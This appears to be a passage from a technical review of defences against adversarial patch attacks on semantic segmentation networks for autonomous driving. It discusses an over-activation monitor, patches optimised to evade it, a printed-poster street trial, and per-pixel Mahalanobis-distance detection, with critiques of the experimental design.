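Averaging doesn't limit the influence of a patch inside either network, so the result gives little evidence about the cause. The noise was Gaussian, and averaging may help less in heavy snow, where SegFormer has no clear lead inside the corrupted blocks. The team compared values of γ on the same images used to report the results, and placed the attacks in the centre by default. A fairer test would choose γ on some images and placements and report the results on others. Averaging would also require the car to run both networks on every frame.

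### Detecting a patch from over-active features

Rossolini and colleagues found that effective patches produce unusually high values inside the network. They used this finding to build a monitor, which uses the values at the first layer where the network's parallel branches join.

1. At each position, take the largest absolute value over all channels.
2. Subtract the mean for clean images and divide by the standard deviation.
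3. Keep only values above a threshold that 99.9% of values from clean images fall below.
4. Add up the remaining values, and raise an alert if the total exceeds a second threshold.

The team calculated the clean statistics from 1,000 Cityscapes training images and set the alert threshold with clean and attacked versions of another 1,000. For BiSeNet, the totals for clean and attacked validation images did not overlap, so a range of thresholds separated them perfectly. Larger patches gave higher totals.

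Keeping only one value per position makes the monitor fast. HyperNeuron, the earlier method it builds on, added about 20% to ICNet's running time and 50% to BiSeNet's. The new monitor detected patches about as well and added only a small delay.

Perfect separation is less impressive when the attacker doesn't know about the monitor. The team therefore also optimised patches to avoid detection. They gave a weight of β to causing errors and 1 − β to keeping the internal values small, and varied β from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. (One sentence in the paper reverses the meaning of β, but the equation and results agree.)

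Against ICNet, patches with a low β were hard to detect but did little more damage than random ones. As β rose, the patches became more harmful and easier to detect. With the alert threshold set using patches at β = 0.8, the monitor caught those with β of 0.8 or higher and raised no false alerts. It missed every tested patch at 0.7 or below, but these did less damage. The reported results for BiSeNet and DDRNet are similar.

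Rossolini and colleagues' experiment shows a trade-off between damage and over-activation for one type of attack. This is weaker than their conclusion that the two are intrinsically linked. Their penalty acts on all the internal values, including those the monitor ignores because they are below its first threshold. The attacker therefore gave up some damage to suppress values that would never have caused an alert. Penalising only the monitor's own total would be a harder test.

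### The street trial

The team tested the monitor on a printed poster at a position, size and lighting they had not used for tuning. Printed patches activate the network less than digital ones do, so they lowered the alert threshold until the monitor flagged 1% of the clean calibration images.

Of the video frames the team shows, the monitor flagged frames 22 and 24, when the camera was close to the poster, but missed the earlier ones. The poster had changed few labels in most of those earlier frames, but the team points out that it visibly affected several areas in frame 18. A car would therefore have received the alert only after some errors had appeared.

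When the team covered the poster with white pixels in the flagged frames, the totals fell clearly below the threshold, which shows that the poster caused the high values. This test doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise false alerts on ordinary streets in the same city. At 20 frames per second, a false alert rate of 1% means one false alert every five seconds on average, though they would probably come in bursts because consecutive frames are similar.

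### Finding the mislabelled pixels

Rossolini and colleagues' monitor gives one alert for the whole frame. Nakka and Salzmann instead tried to find the individual pixels that the network mislabels. This is harder than finding the patch, because an indirect attack does not change those pixels.

From training images, they calculated the average features μ_c of each class c at every layer of the network, and one covariance matrix Σ per layer, which describes how the features vary around those averages. For a feature vector x at one position, they calculate

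C(x) = max over c of −(x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

The score C is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. For example, if a single feature has a variance of 1 and averages 2 for road and 6 for cars, a value of 2.5 gives C = −0.25, which is typical of road. A value of 4 gives C = −4 because it is far from both averages. A small classifier then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether an attack has changed the pixel's label. A similar classifier uses the scores summed over all positions to decide whether someone has attacked the image.

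The table shows the area under the ROC curve on Cityscapes. The universal perturbation was in the centre of the frame, and the selected regions were the background tiles an optimiser had found most effective.

| Network | Universal, whole image | Universal, per pixel | Selected regions, whole image | Selected regions, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| PSPNet | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
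| PSANet | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| DANet | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

An older method checks whether the network gives consistent labels in overlapping crops of the image. It scored at least 0.89 on attacks that covered the whole image, but only 0.50 to 0.71 on local attacks. A monitor that detects whole-image attacks well can therefore be much worse at detecting patches.

The per-pixel figures are good but may not be good enough for a car. A score of 0.82 means the method rates a randomly chosen fooled pixel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time, but it doesn't give the number of false alerts. In a 512 × 1024 image where an attack has changed 11% of the labels, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of the other pixels would produce about 23,000 false flags. Nakka and Salzmann conclude that their method for locating fooled pixels needs improvement.

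Their main experiments include attacks at many positions but none optimised to avoid this monitor. Such an attack might succeed because the formula measures the distance to the nearest class average, whether or not that class is correct. If an attack moved a road pixel's features all the way to the sidewalk average, the pixel would look like ordinary sidewalk. The method may therefore work best on attacks that push features only part of the way, and an attacker who knew about it would have a reason to push further.

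### From an alert to correct labels

Once a monitor has found a patch, the system could cover it and run the network again, without trying the many masks that the certificates require. The street trial did this by hand, using white rectangles.

Neither monitor gives the poster's location, which is needed to cover it automatically. Rossolini and colleagues add up the over-active values, which discards their positions. Nakka and Salzmann locate the wrong labels, but these may be on a stretch of road far from the poster. Covering those pixels would hide the road and leave the poster in view.

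The over-activation monitor computes a value for each position before summing them, and the highest values might show where the patch is. They might instead be spread across the frame, because the patch's influence has already passed through several layers by then. One could test this by covering the most over-active region, running the network again and measuring accuracy outside the patch. Repeating the procedure on clean images would show how often it covers a harmless billboard or a pedestrian.
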